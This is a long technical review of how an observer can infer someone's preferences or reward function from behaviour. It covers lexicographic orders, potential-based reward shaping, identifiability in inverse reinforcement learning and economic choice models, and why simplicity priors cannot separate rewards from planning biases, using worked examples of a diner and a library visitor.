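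In *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, George and Ozaki (2025) consider someone who would rather save one adult and four children from a car accident than two adults, three children and three dogs. This person may put children first, then adults, then dogs. Or they may put adults and children on the same level, counting people first and using the number of children to break ties. Both groups have five people, so either ranking fits the choice. To tell the rankings apart, an observer could ask about four children against two adults and three children. Under the first ranking, the person would save the four children, and under the second, the group of five.

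### Letting the orders vote

Cautious inference often gives no answer, so it is little help in predicting the diner's next meal. One alternative is to choose a single order that fits and use it. In *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models*, Yaman, Walsh and colleagues (2008) instead propose predicting whatever most of the compatible orders predict.

Three of the four orders favour the near Chinese meal over the cheap one. If each order is equally likely to be the diner's, the majority prediction is right 75% of the time. An observer who follows one order picked at random is right only 62.5% of the time, because they sometimes pick the order that favours the cheap meal. Giving each order one vote amounts to Bayesian averaging with equal prior weights.

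Yaman and colleagues also let the person ignore some criteria, which adds many more hypotheses. By their formula, nine yes-or-no criteria allow 986,410 models (the paper prints 905,970). They therefore take a vote among a random sample of the models that fit. A second method keeps a single rough order, in which criteria can share a rank, and demotes criteria that favour the rejected option. In the version used in their experiments, the diner's first choice would leave distance and cuisine sharing first place, with price below. This method is quicker to compute, but here it drops the two compatible orders that have price in the middle.

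Tests of both voting methods used simulated agents with random orders of 15 criteria. Each method received between 2 and 20 choices and then predicted 20 new ones, scoring one point for a correct prediction and half a point for a tie. The tests compared them with an existing algorithm that builds one consistent order and breaks ties arbitrarily. Both voting methods had a better average score than the single order at every number of observations. The difference in the worst case was larger. After two observations, the worst single orders scored about 0.3, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

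Rough knowledge of what people care about also helped. If the observer knows which three criteria matter most, which three come next and which three matter least, the number of possible models for nine criteria falls to 646. In an experiment with ten criteria, this information helped most when there were few observations. But all the simulated agents ranked their criteria and never made mistakes, so the experiments show only that voting beats guessing among ranked orders. If the diner trades price against distance, every model that votes may be wrong.

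### Allowing for mistakes and small differences

Cautious inference and voting both need at least one order that fits all the observations, and a single mistake by the diner can leave none. The observer could instead look for the order that fits the most choices, but that problem is NP-hard. Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, solved it exactly for ten criteria with five values each, after reversing 15% of the simulated choices. Their exact method's running time is exponential, so it would be impractical for much longer lists of criteria. They also tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly shuffles the best orders found so far, and its accuracy was within 1% of the exact method's.

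Hüyük and colleagues use probabilities instead. Their method, lexicographically ordered reward inference, gives each objective i its own reward function rᵢ. The probability that the person finds x clearly better than y on that objective is

Pᵢ(x better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ)))

Here αᵢ measures how consistent the person is, much like β in the softmax rule, and εᵢ is the size a difference must reach before the person is more likely than not to act on it. With two objectives, the chance that the person chooses x is

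P(x over y) = P₁(x better) + P₁(no clear difference) × P₂(x better)

The second objective matters only to the extent that the first leaves the choice open. The algorithm learns the reward functions, their order and the thresholds from the choices, so the observer doesn't have to list the criteria in advance.

They applied the method to the allocation of donated livers in the United States, using 4,070 patients on the 2019 waiting list and 3,942 organs. They counted each allocation as a preference for the recipient over everyone else who was waiting, which gave about 2.45 million comparisons. They described each patient by need (based on expected survival without a transplant) and benefit (the extra days of life the organ would bring).

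In a model with a single reward function, one day of need counted as much as 1.6 days of benefit, so a large enough benefit could outweigh any difference in need. In the ranked model, need came first. Dividing that model's threshold of 0.8944 by its weight of 0.0139 on each day of need gives about 64 days. Hüyük and colleagues accordingly report that no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days.

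The choices alone don't show that the ranked model is right. Its best support comes from the American allocation system, which offers each liver to a patient based on how sick they are. Clinicians may then decline it in the hope of a more beneficial one. This also means the hierarchy may describe a two-step procedure carried out by different people, rather than the priorities of anyone involved.

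In a simulated cancer-treatment task, Hüyük and colleagues programmed the expert to protect the patient's white blood cells first and shrink the tumour second. After learning from 1,000 comparisons, the ranked model correctly predicted 92.4% of new preferences. The single reward function predicted 89.1%, only about three points fewer, even though it was the wrong kind of model for this expert.

### Recent work on learning priorities

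Several newer methods relax the assumption that an observer sees clear comparisons between options with known criteria. In *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) learn from sales records, which list what customers bought but not what they turned down. They assume that customers more often buy the items they rank higher, and prove that the number of sales needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of criteria. In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) compare whole sequences of events, as an observer of paths would, and learn both the goals and their order of priority.

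The way an analyst summarises choices can create a hierarchy. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked language models to choose between hypothetical patients, then ranked the patient profiles by their share of wins and, separately, by the Kemeny–Young method, which finds the order that disagrees with the fewest pairwise results. For one Claude 3.5 model, the Kemeny–Young ranking showed a strict priority of drinking habits over age, but the ranking by wins, based on the same choices, did not.

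*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) also uses choices between kidney patients, but tries to recover the rule behind them. Its simulated decision-makers follow rules that people described in earlier interviews and surveys, such as tallying, or ignoring differences beyond a threshold. The fitted models predict the choices accurately and show how each decision-maker transforms the features before comparing patients.

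A person may also have several priorities and no settled way of combining them. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of someone who wants a runaway trolley to spare as many people as possible and also to spare family members, but must choose between saving 1,000 strangers and saving their mother. If forced to answer, such a person might fall back on a ranked order, follow some bias or pick at random. In simulations, a learner that didn't account for this lost a lot of accuracy on some measures and a little on others. Letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions the learner needed, but the diner on the street can't report indecision.

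## Different reward functions that produce the same behaviour

Even if an observer could watch a person forever and learn exactly what she does in every situation that can arise on her street, many reward functions would still fit her behaviour. Some differ only in their units, but others imply that she enjoys different things, and these can lead to different predictions if the street changes. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 point that people's decision rules change with their circumstances. Predicting what people will do in new circumstances therefore requires knowing the rewards behind those rules.

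### Three causes

Amin and Singh trace the ambiguity to three causes: constant rewards, changes of scale, and different rewards that share an optimal policy.

Any behaviour is optimal for someone who values every outcome equally. If the observer assumes a perfect planner, then no number of experiments can rule out total indifference. An indifferent person may happen to walk exactly like a lover of Japanese food, so any algorithm that always recognised indifference would misjudge some people who do care. Amin and Singh therefore ask only that an algorithm identify everyone who isn't indifferent, and they accept any answer about someone who is. Indifference is easier to detect under the softmax rule, because an indifferent agent chooses at random and a long record will show it.

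Amin and Singh remove differences in scale by setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change which policies are best in their setting, because the process never ends and every policy collects the same extra reward. If the process ended when the walker reached lunch, a bonus for each step would favour longer walks.

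For the remaining cause, they describe an agent in a maze who always takes the shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent goes through y whenever a shortest route to x allows it. The agent's behaviour in the first maze fits both explanations. A rearranged maze shows that y is rewarding, and another shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. The diner's unknown second choice is the same kind of ambiguity.

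### Potential shaping

Other reward functions survive any rearrangement of the maze. To build one, choose a number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential, and set it to zero wherever the episode ends. Then change the reward for every move from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step the agent has to wait. Over a path from s₀ to sₙ, the added terms come to

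[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. If the path ends where the potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends only on where the agent starts, so it changes the total for every route from there equally and doesn't affect which route is best.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 takes two steps, first to a park and then to a restaurant. The table shows how the rewards change when the park has a potential of 5 and the start has a potential of 0.

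| | Reaching the park | Reaching the restaurant | Total from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Shaped | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |

The original rewards describe someone who crosses the park to get to lunch, while the shaped rewards seem to describe someone who enjoys the park and likes the lunch only half as much. The two people would still make the same choices if offered other options. A café in the park worth 6 to the first person is worth 6 − 5 = 1 to the second, and both prefer the restaurant by 4. If the second person reaches the park and turns back, she gains 4.5 for arriving and loses 5 for leaving one step later, a discounted total of 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.

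Without that balance, behaviour can change. Suppose she gets 4.5 each time she reaches the park and loses nothing when she leaves. Walking to lunch is worth 4.5 + 9 = 13.5, but pacing between the start and the park forever is worth 4.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 23.7. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other added reward is guaranteed to preserve them without further knowledge of the environment. They were studying bonuses added to help an agent learn faster, and traced some well-known bugs to bonuses that were not potential shaping.

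Watching someone learn doesn't help much either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner who receives potential-based shaping rewards with one who receives none but whose initial action-value estimates include the same potential. The two update their estimates identically and, for a broad class of policies, behave identically. If a newcomer walks through a park, an observer therefore can't tell whether she enjoys the park or started out expecting something good beyond it.

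### What each kind of behaviour determines

Skalse and colleagues describe the ambiguity by sorting reward functions into groups. Let f be the function that maps a reward function to the data an observer sees, such as the agent's policy. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and these groups form the invariance partition of f. With unlimited data, the observer can identify the group that contains the true reward function, but not which member it is.

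For example, a diner can rank three restaurants in six ways. If all three are open and the diner never makes mistakes, rankings with the same favourite produce the same behaviour, so the six rankings form three groups of two.

For full reward functions, which ones produce the same behaviour depends on how the agent chooses. Skalse and colleagues work out the groups for optimal agents, agents who follow the softmax rule, and maximum causal entropy agents. A maximum causal entropy agent also follows a softmax rule, but it gets a bonus for keeping its choices random and accounts for its own future randomness when it plans.

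| Policy | Changes to the reward function that leave the policy the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Softmax, fixed β | Potential shaping; moving reward between possible next states without changing its average |
| Maximum causal entropy, fixed β | The same as for softmax |

An observer learns least about the reward function from an optimal policy. For any choice of state values, a reward function fits the policy if its rewards make the optimal actions achieve those values exactly and every other action fall short, by any amount. The observer learns that the agent prefers Japanese food to Chinese, but not by how much.

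Softmax choices do show how much more the diner values one meal than another. If the diner eats Japanese on 67% of days and Chinese on 24%, the natural logarithm of the ratio of those shares is about 1, which is the difference in value when β = 1. The absolute values remain unknown, because meals worth 102, 101 and 100 would produce the same shares as meals worth 2, 1 and 0.

Moving reward between possible next states is relevant only when the next state depends on chance. Suppose a restaurant is open on half of all days, and the diner can't check before she sets out. A reward of 10 if it is open and 0 if it is closed averages 5, the same as a reward of 5 either way, so we can't tell from her decisions about setting out which of the two reward functions she has.

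Cao and colleagues count what is missing for maximum-entropy agents. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function contains n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. In a building with four rooms and three actions per room, the observer needs 12 numbers and gets 8. Their theorem shows that the other four can be anything. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, and for any value v(s) for each state, exactly one reward function produces both:

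f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here λ is the weight of the bonus for randomness, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The terms with v are potential shaping with the sign reversed.

Setting v to zero everywhere leaves a reward of λ log π(a | s), which depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. An agent with this reward never looks ahead and likes each step for its own sake. This reward explains someone's walk to a favourite restaurant as well as any reward for eating there. Cao and colleagues point out that many inference methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent. More generally, we can't separate the reward someone gets now from the reward she expects later by watching her in only one setting.

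Asking her to choose between fragments of walks can distinguish the two reward functions. Skalse and colleagues show that if someone makes softmax choices between such fragments, an unlimited number of choices determines the reward of every possible step. In the example, walking to the park and stopping there is worth 0 under the original rewards and 4.5 under the shaped ones. Complete walks from the start are worth the same under both, so choices between those alone could not distinguish them.

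### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether any of this matters depends on what the observer wants to know. Let g be the function that turns a reward function into the answer the observer needs. By Skalse and colleagues' criterion, the ambiguity is harmless if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all pairs of reward functions. In other words, all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result in the intended use. For an observer who knows only that the diner ranks Japanese first, the ambiguity is harmless when predicting lunch on a day when everything is open. It is harmful when predicting lunch on a day when the Japanese restaurant is closed.

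Potential shaping does not change which route is best on the same street, but it can lead to a wrong answer about whether the walker would miss the park. Processing the data differently does not fix this, because anything computed from a policy is as ambiguous as the policy.

An observer can sometimes measure how much better one policy is than another without knowing the reward function. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show how to do this for a softmax agent by using log π(a | s), the short-sighted reward function from above, in place of the true one. This gives the right difference because replacing the true reward function with another that fits the behaviour shifts the value of every policy by the same amount.

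Their result also covers what the agent would do if some options disappeared. If the softmax diner eats Chinese on 24% of days and Mexican on 9%, then without the Japanese restaurant she should eat Chinese on about 73% of days. This prediction depends heavily on the softmax rule, under which the remaining options keep their relative shares. Raval and colleagues' study of hospital closures gives reason for caution, since the most popular fallback hospitals received more patients than standard models predicted.

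As van der Laan and colleagues stress, the comparison of policies holds only for the same discount factor and the same transition probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.5, the walk through the park is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 under the original rewards and 4.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7 under the shaped ones. If a stall at the start sells a snack worth 6, both walkers pass it by at a discount factor of 0.9, because the walk is worth 9 to each. At 0.5, the first walker stops for the snack and the second goes on.

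### Watching in a second setting

Cao and colleagues prove that two policies produced by the same reward function can determine it up to a constant, if the policies come from two discount factors or from sufficiently different environments. Each policy alone fits a family of reward functions, one for every choice of v. The true reward function must belong to both families, and under suitable conditions the only functions they share differ by a constant. In the park example, a potential that exactly trades enjoyment now against enjoyment later at a discount factor of 0.9 no longer does so at 0.5.

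The observer has to know both policies, both discount factors, the transition probabilities and λ. The two settings must also differ enough that no varying potential in one has the same effect on rewards as a varying potential in the other. With four rooms and three actions, there are 12 equations for 8 unknown values, so this second condition usually holds if the actions lead to varied enough places. If the settings are nearly alike, however, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward function.

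Two people with different discount factors might have the same tastes but different patience. An observer would need to know how patient each person is, and van der Laan and colleagues note that choices don't reveal this without further assumptions.

Whether a change of environment can distinguish the two walkers depends on what their rewards are for. Suppose roadworks send everyone who sets off towards the park straight home. If the 4.5 in the shaped rewards was for setting off, the walker with those rewards still gets it, so she will pass up a snack worth 2 at the start, while the walker with the original rewards will take it. If the 4.5 was for arriving in the park, neither walker gets anything for setting off, and both will take the snack.

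Cao and colleagues' theorem assumes that rewards depend only on the state and the action, as in the first case. Skalse and colleagues let rewards depend on the next state as well, and their conclusion is much more pessimistic. Wherever an action's consequences have changed, the reward functions that fitted the old data can assign it any average reward. The two results are compatible, but an observer has to decide which assumption suits the person on the street.

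A deadline, like a second discount factor, can help an observer identify the reward function. The choice at the last step depends only on the immediate reward and the value of the final outcome, while earlier choices also depend on the rewards in between. Cao and colleagues show that comparing behaviour at different times before the deadline can identify a reward function that doesn't change over time, if the observer knows the value of the final outcome and the available moves are varied enough. On a map without chance events, where the walker can stand still at the start and reach every state within d moves, d + 1 steps are enough. The observer would have to watch many walks to learn the policy at each step.

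For perfect planners, Amin and Singh instead let the observer design the choices. The observer first finds the best and worst states by direct comparison, then offers the planner a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on those two. If the diner is indifferent between a certain Chinese meal and a 70% chance of Japanese with a 30% chance of Mexican, Chinese is worth 0.7 on a scale from Mexican at 0 to Japanese at 1. Since each experiment can test many states at once, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error.

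Real observers rarely have that much control. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the observer could only add walls to a ten-by-ten maze in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best method that used a single maze was still off by more than 5 on the value of at least one square, although it had access to the agent's entire policy.

### Fixing a payoff in advance

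Economists instead address the ambiguity with extra assumptions, which requires data from only one setting. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe people who always choose what is best for them at the time, but whose tastes include momentary shocks that the economist can't see. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that with a standard distribution of shocks, this model yields exactly the same behaviour as the maximum-entropy model. The two therefore can't be told apart from records of states and actions, and they share the same ambiguity. In the classic analysis, *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) derive exactly how much such data leave undetermined and examine which extra assumptions would help.

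Economists usually assume that they know the payoff of one action in each state, called the anchor, and can set that payoff to zero. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the economist specifies the replacement cost in advance.

The method works on a smaller version of the park walk. At the start, the diner can walk to the park or go home. In the park, she can eat at the restaurant or go home. Going home ends the trip, and the observer assumes it is worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and she follows the softmax rule with β = 1. She goes home from the start on 12.9% of days, and from the park on 11.9% of the days she gets there.

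1. In the park, log(0.881 / 0.119) is about 2, so eating is worth 2 more than going home. Since going home is worth 0, the meal is worth 2.
2. Under the softmax rule, the value of being somewhere is the value of any action there minus the logarithm of its probability. The value of being in the park is therefore 0 − log 0.119, or about 2.13.
3. At the start, log(0.871 / 0.129) is about 1.9, so walking on is worth about 1.9. The prospect of being in the park accounts for 0.9 × 2.13, which is also about 1.9. Reaching the park is therefore worth nothing in itself.

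If the anchor action leads to another state instead of ending the trip, the second step becomes an equation linking the values of different states. Kang shows that this equation has only one solution.

The conclusion about the park is reliable only if the zero is correct. The diner would behave identically if reaching the park were worth 0.9 to her, the meal 1, and going home from the park −1, but the method would still give the result that she gets nothing from the park. If the observer wants to know what the diner enjoys, the zero is a factual claim about her that needs to be checked. Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", which is true in the sense that it doesn't exclude any pattern of behaviour. Van der Laan and colleagues allow some flexibility by fixing the average payoff across several actions in each state, an average that an observer may be able to take from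 other data.

Another common assumption is that rewards depend only on where the agent is. This rules out most potential shaping, because shaping usually changes the reward of different actions by different amounts. Cao and colleagues give a test for maps without chance events. Two states are linked if the agent can go to either from the same state, or if a chain of linked states connects them. The observer can identify the reward function up to a constant only if all states are linked.

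The restaurant corridor fails this test. Every move goes from one group of places to the other. The first group contains Rooms 1 and 3 and the Chinese and Japanese restaurants, and the second contains Rooms 2 and 4 and the Mexican restaurant. Suppose we change any reward function for the corridor by adding 1 for each place in the first group and subtracting 0.9 for Rooms 2 and 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward of every walk from Room 1 to a meal rises by exactly 1. For the walk to the Mexican restaurant, the increase is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 1.

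Multiplying these changes by 5 adds 5 to the reward for the Japanese meal and nothing to the reward for the Mexican one, which may reverse their order. A walker who always eats Mexican may therefore like Japanese food better and hate Room 4. Letting her stand still in Room 2 would link the two groups and remove the ambiguity.

Machine-learning researchers have tried to separate rewards from potentials automatically, using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Kang finds that this succeeds only when rewards depend on the state alone, nothing happens by chance, the map is well connected and well covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum.

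### Keeping the whole set

An observer who can't justify such assumptions can report every reward function that fits, which recent work calls the feasible reward set. For a perfect planner, a reward function is in this set if it satisfies a list of linear inequalities, each ruling out one way the agent could have done better.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several imperfect agents who share one true reward function. For each agent, the observer must know a limit on how much reward the agent loses through its mistakes. The feasible set contains the reward functions under which every agent stays within its limit. Adding an agent can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

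Kim and colleagues also show that shrinkage is guaranteed if the newcomer's limit is smaller than the share of its time it spends on new combinations of state and action, divided by the number of combinations that earlier agents tried. For example, if earlier agents tried ten combinations and the newcomer spends half its time on others, a limit below 0.05 is enough, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1. Under further conditions, imperfect agents can reveal as much as a perfect one would, even if none of them is close to perfect.

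Constant rewards also fit here, because no choice loses any reward if all outcomes are equally good. Kim and colleagues therefore need an extra criterion to choose a useful reward function from the set. The limits also have to be right, because one that is too strict can exclude the true reward function. In principle, an observer could treat one diner's walks on different days as the walks of different agents, but would have to know how far each walk fell short of her best.

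### From a known policy to one path

Most of these theorems assume the observer already knows the agent's policy. Cao and colleagues show that the observer can estimate the policy from a single path, by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, if the path is endless and keeps returning to every state. This method fails on a short walk. A walker who goes from Room 1 to Room 4 makes one choice in each of the first three rooms, so the estimate gives those choices a probability of 100%. The formula for the reward function then takes the logarithm of zero for every action she didn't take, which makes those actions infinitely bad.

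Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that with n independent paths, the squared error in the estimated reward function shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so halving the error takes four times as many paths. A guarantee of this kind is of little use with a single path. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer can list. Their measure of error ignores differences between reward functions that never affect behaviour, which no number of paths would reveal.

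Skalse and colleagues show that if the walker never makes mistakes, her path is also consistent with almost any rewards for the places she avoided, as long as going there wouldn't have been better than what she did.

The theorems therefore put a lower limit on the ambiguity of one path, which can't separate reward functions that produce the same policy.

The observer in the corridor avoids much of this by considering only six rankings of meals and assuming that the rooms have no value. This assumption rules out potential shaping, because any potential would assign value to some room or move. Closing a restaurant was enough to reveal her second choice, but it may not reveal whether she enjoys the walk. To learn that, the observer would need a different discount factor, a deadline or a payoff known in advance, and would still need a correct model of how she plans.

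## Beliefs, mistakes and habits as rival explanations

Harold's walk to the locked library could reflect a mild wish for a book and confidence that the library was open, or a desperate need for a book and only a faint hope that it was open. The restaurant examples mostly avoided this problem by assuming that the observer knows what the walker believes and how well she plans. If the observer knows neither, a preference, a belief, a mistake or a habit could each explain the same walk, and the compatible set has to include every combination of these that would produce it.

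### Belief against desire

Suppose the walk lowers Harold's utility by 2, getting the book raises it by v, and he believes the library is open with probability p. His expected utility gain from setting out is then pv − 2.

| Harold | p | v | pv − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild desire, confident | 0.9 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Moderate desire, unsure | 0.5 | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| Desperate, doubtful | 0.1 | 27 | 0.7 |

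Under the softmax rule with β = 1, each of these Harolds sets out on about 67% of such Sundays. Even if Harold never learned from the locked door, an observer could infer only the product pv from a long record of his Sundays.

Baker and colleagues point out that the desperate explanation is more plausible if Harold turns up at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday. Suppose one student in twenty is desperate for the book and values it at 27, while the rest have a mild interest and value it at 3. Suppose also that every student is either confident, giving the library a 90% chance of being open, or doubtful, giving it a 10% chance. If 99% of students are confident at noon on Tuesday, Harold is about 1,900 times as likely to be mild and confident as desperate and doubtful. If only 1% are confident at midnight on Saturday, he is about five times as likely to be desperate and doubtful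 as mild and confident. The walk is equally probable under both explanations, so the difference between the two times comes entirely from the context.

The true explanation may also be missing from the list. If Harold arrives with a book due tomorrow, he may know that the library is closed and have come to use the night drop box.

Uncertainty about the walker's beliefs also adds possible rankings in the restaurant corridor. In path 4 everything is open and she stops at the Chinese restaurant, where she can't see the Japanese one. Two rankings fit if she expected the Japanese restaurant to be open. The ranking Japanese, Chinese, Mexican also fits if she may have heard that it was closed. Path 9, where she turns back although everything is open, fitted no ranking. But Baker and colleagues' model allows a small chance that an agent overlooks something in plain view. If she failed to notice that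 the Japanese restaurant was open, path 9 has the same explanation as path 1.

Some paths reveal both what a person wants and what they believe. In one of Baker and colleagues' examples, a student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. He evidently prefers Korean food to Lebanese, so he wasn't hoping for the Lebanese truck. The best explanation is that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, though it isn't on campus that day.

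### More unknowns than data

In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) give a formula for the number of unknowns an observer would have to infer. A complete policy for the building with four rooms and three actions per room supplies 8 numbers, but the formula gives 57 unknowns: a discount factor, 8 rewards and 48 probabilities for where the agent thinks each action will lead.

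Economists often remove the 48 by assuming rational expectations, which means that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. This would be a poor assumption for Harold. If the library never opens on Sundays and he knows it, he would have no reason to go there for a book, however much he valued it.

Researchers can also assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that treats winning a game as worth 1 and losing it as worth 0. Researchers can then use the direction of the players' serves to infer how the players think each serve affects their chances of winning, provided they place some restrictions on the form those beliefs can take.

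An observer whose model leaves out beliefs can mistake their effects for preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model omits. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed will seem to dislike the bridge.

### Every reward fits some planner

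Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how the agent plans. They give this observer the agent's complete policy π, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. A planner p, which can be any function from reward functions to policies, forms a compatible pair with a reward function R if

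p(R) = π

For every reward function, some planner produces the observed policy π. One example is the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So if the observer can choose any planner, someone who eats Japanese food every day may love it, hate it or not care.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs, which fit any behaviour at all:

| What the agent wants | How it plans | What that implies |
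|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every reward is 0 | Produces π regardless of the rewards | Everything it does is habit |
| 1 for whatever it does in each state, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Everything it does is ideal |
| −1 for whatever it does in each state, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Everything it does is the worst option |

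A path that fits one preference ranking also fits the opposite ranking if the walker always acts against it. For example, a walker who plans well and likes Japanese food best and Mexican least takes the same steps as one with the opposite tastes who always does the reverse of what would satisfy them.

Closing restaurants doesn't help here. It revealed the walker's second choice only because the observer assumed that she planned well. The policy π already includes what she does when the Japanese restaurant is closed, so every compatible pair reproduces that behaviour too.

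Because all these pairs predict the same behaviour, someone who knows the policy can predict her lunch despite the ambiguity, but the ambiguity matters if they want to choose lunch for her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, some compatible reward function makes the helper's loss at least half the largest loss possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

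The degenerate pairs look contrived, so an observer might hope to exclude them by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

1. Any compatible pair gives the policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
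2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the habit, they amount to "do this whatever the rewards are" and "set every reward to zero".
3. The habit is therefore nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. In symbols, K(habit) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every compatible pair, where c is a small constant.
4. Turning a sensible pair into its mirror image takes only two changes of sign, so the two are about equally complex.
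5. A sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks, namely which actions were mistakes and how bad each mistake was. It is therefore probably more complex than the degenerate pairs.

The evidence cited for the last step is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's planning would have to quantify every such quirk. People also disagree about which choices are rational, both between cultures and within them, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

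Armstrong and Mindermann present this fifth step as a conjecture. Even if it is false and the sensible pair is as simple as the habit, simplicity would still not rule out the habit.

The constant c is a more serious weakness. Complexity depends on the programming language, and in some languages the sensible pair has the shortest description of all. Armstrong and Mindermann dismiss those languages as unreasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, a difference of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million, so hypotheses that tie "up to a constant" may have very different weights. This objection is weak against the mirror image, because an instruction to pick the lowest value is as short as one to pick the highest.

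Habit may also not be a real alternative to planning. If the walker does plan, the shortest program for her habit may itself work out the way to the best open restaurant. Her preference would then still exist, but as part of the planner.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that also penalising long running times would not rule out the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which the agent acts from habit in half of all states and ideally in the rest.

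### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are claims about the planner or the rewards that observation alone cannot establish. One example is the softmax rule with a positive β. In a single choice, reversing the sign of β and of every value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the observer can't tell from the choices that β is positive. Assuming a positive β rules out the mirror image, in which all these signs are reversed. It also rules out the explanation that the person has no preferences and acts from habit, because under the softmax rule someone with no preferences would choose at random.

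The softmax rule still allows the explanation in which everything is ideal, because the short-sighted reward log π(a | s) fits any softmax policy. The observer could exclude this explanation by assuming that the walker cares about meals and not individual steps.

People make the same mistakes repeatedly, and an observer who treats mistakes as random will interpret a repeated mistake as a preference. If a walker always forgets that a Japanese restaurant has a lunch menu, she will seem to dislike eating there.

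One reply is that an observer can learn people's biases from data. Researchers could study how people plan in tasks where their goals are known, then apply the result elsewhere. This avoids the theorem only by assuming the goals in the first set of tasks. It also assumes that people plan the same way in both settings. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues, who pioneered learning a model of the agent from data in 2019, found significant practical difficulties.

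Other researchers specify possible biases, such as short-sightedness, in advance and infer them together with the preferences. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the agent led to large errors in the inferred rewards, while more accurate models led to smaller errors. Data can therefore help a great deal once the observer has chosen a family of planners.

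Another reply is that shared human psychology supplies the missing assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann largely agree. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often match. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. An artificial observer could use these assumptions, but people's agreement doesn't prove them correct, and differences between cultures suggest that some are specific to particular cultures.

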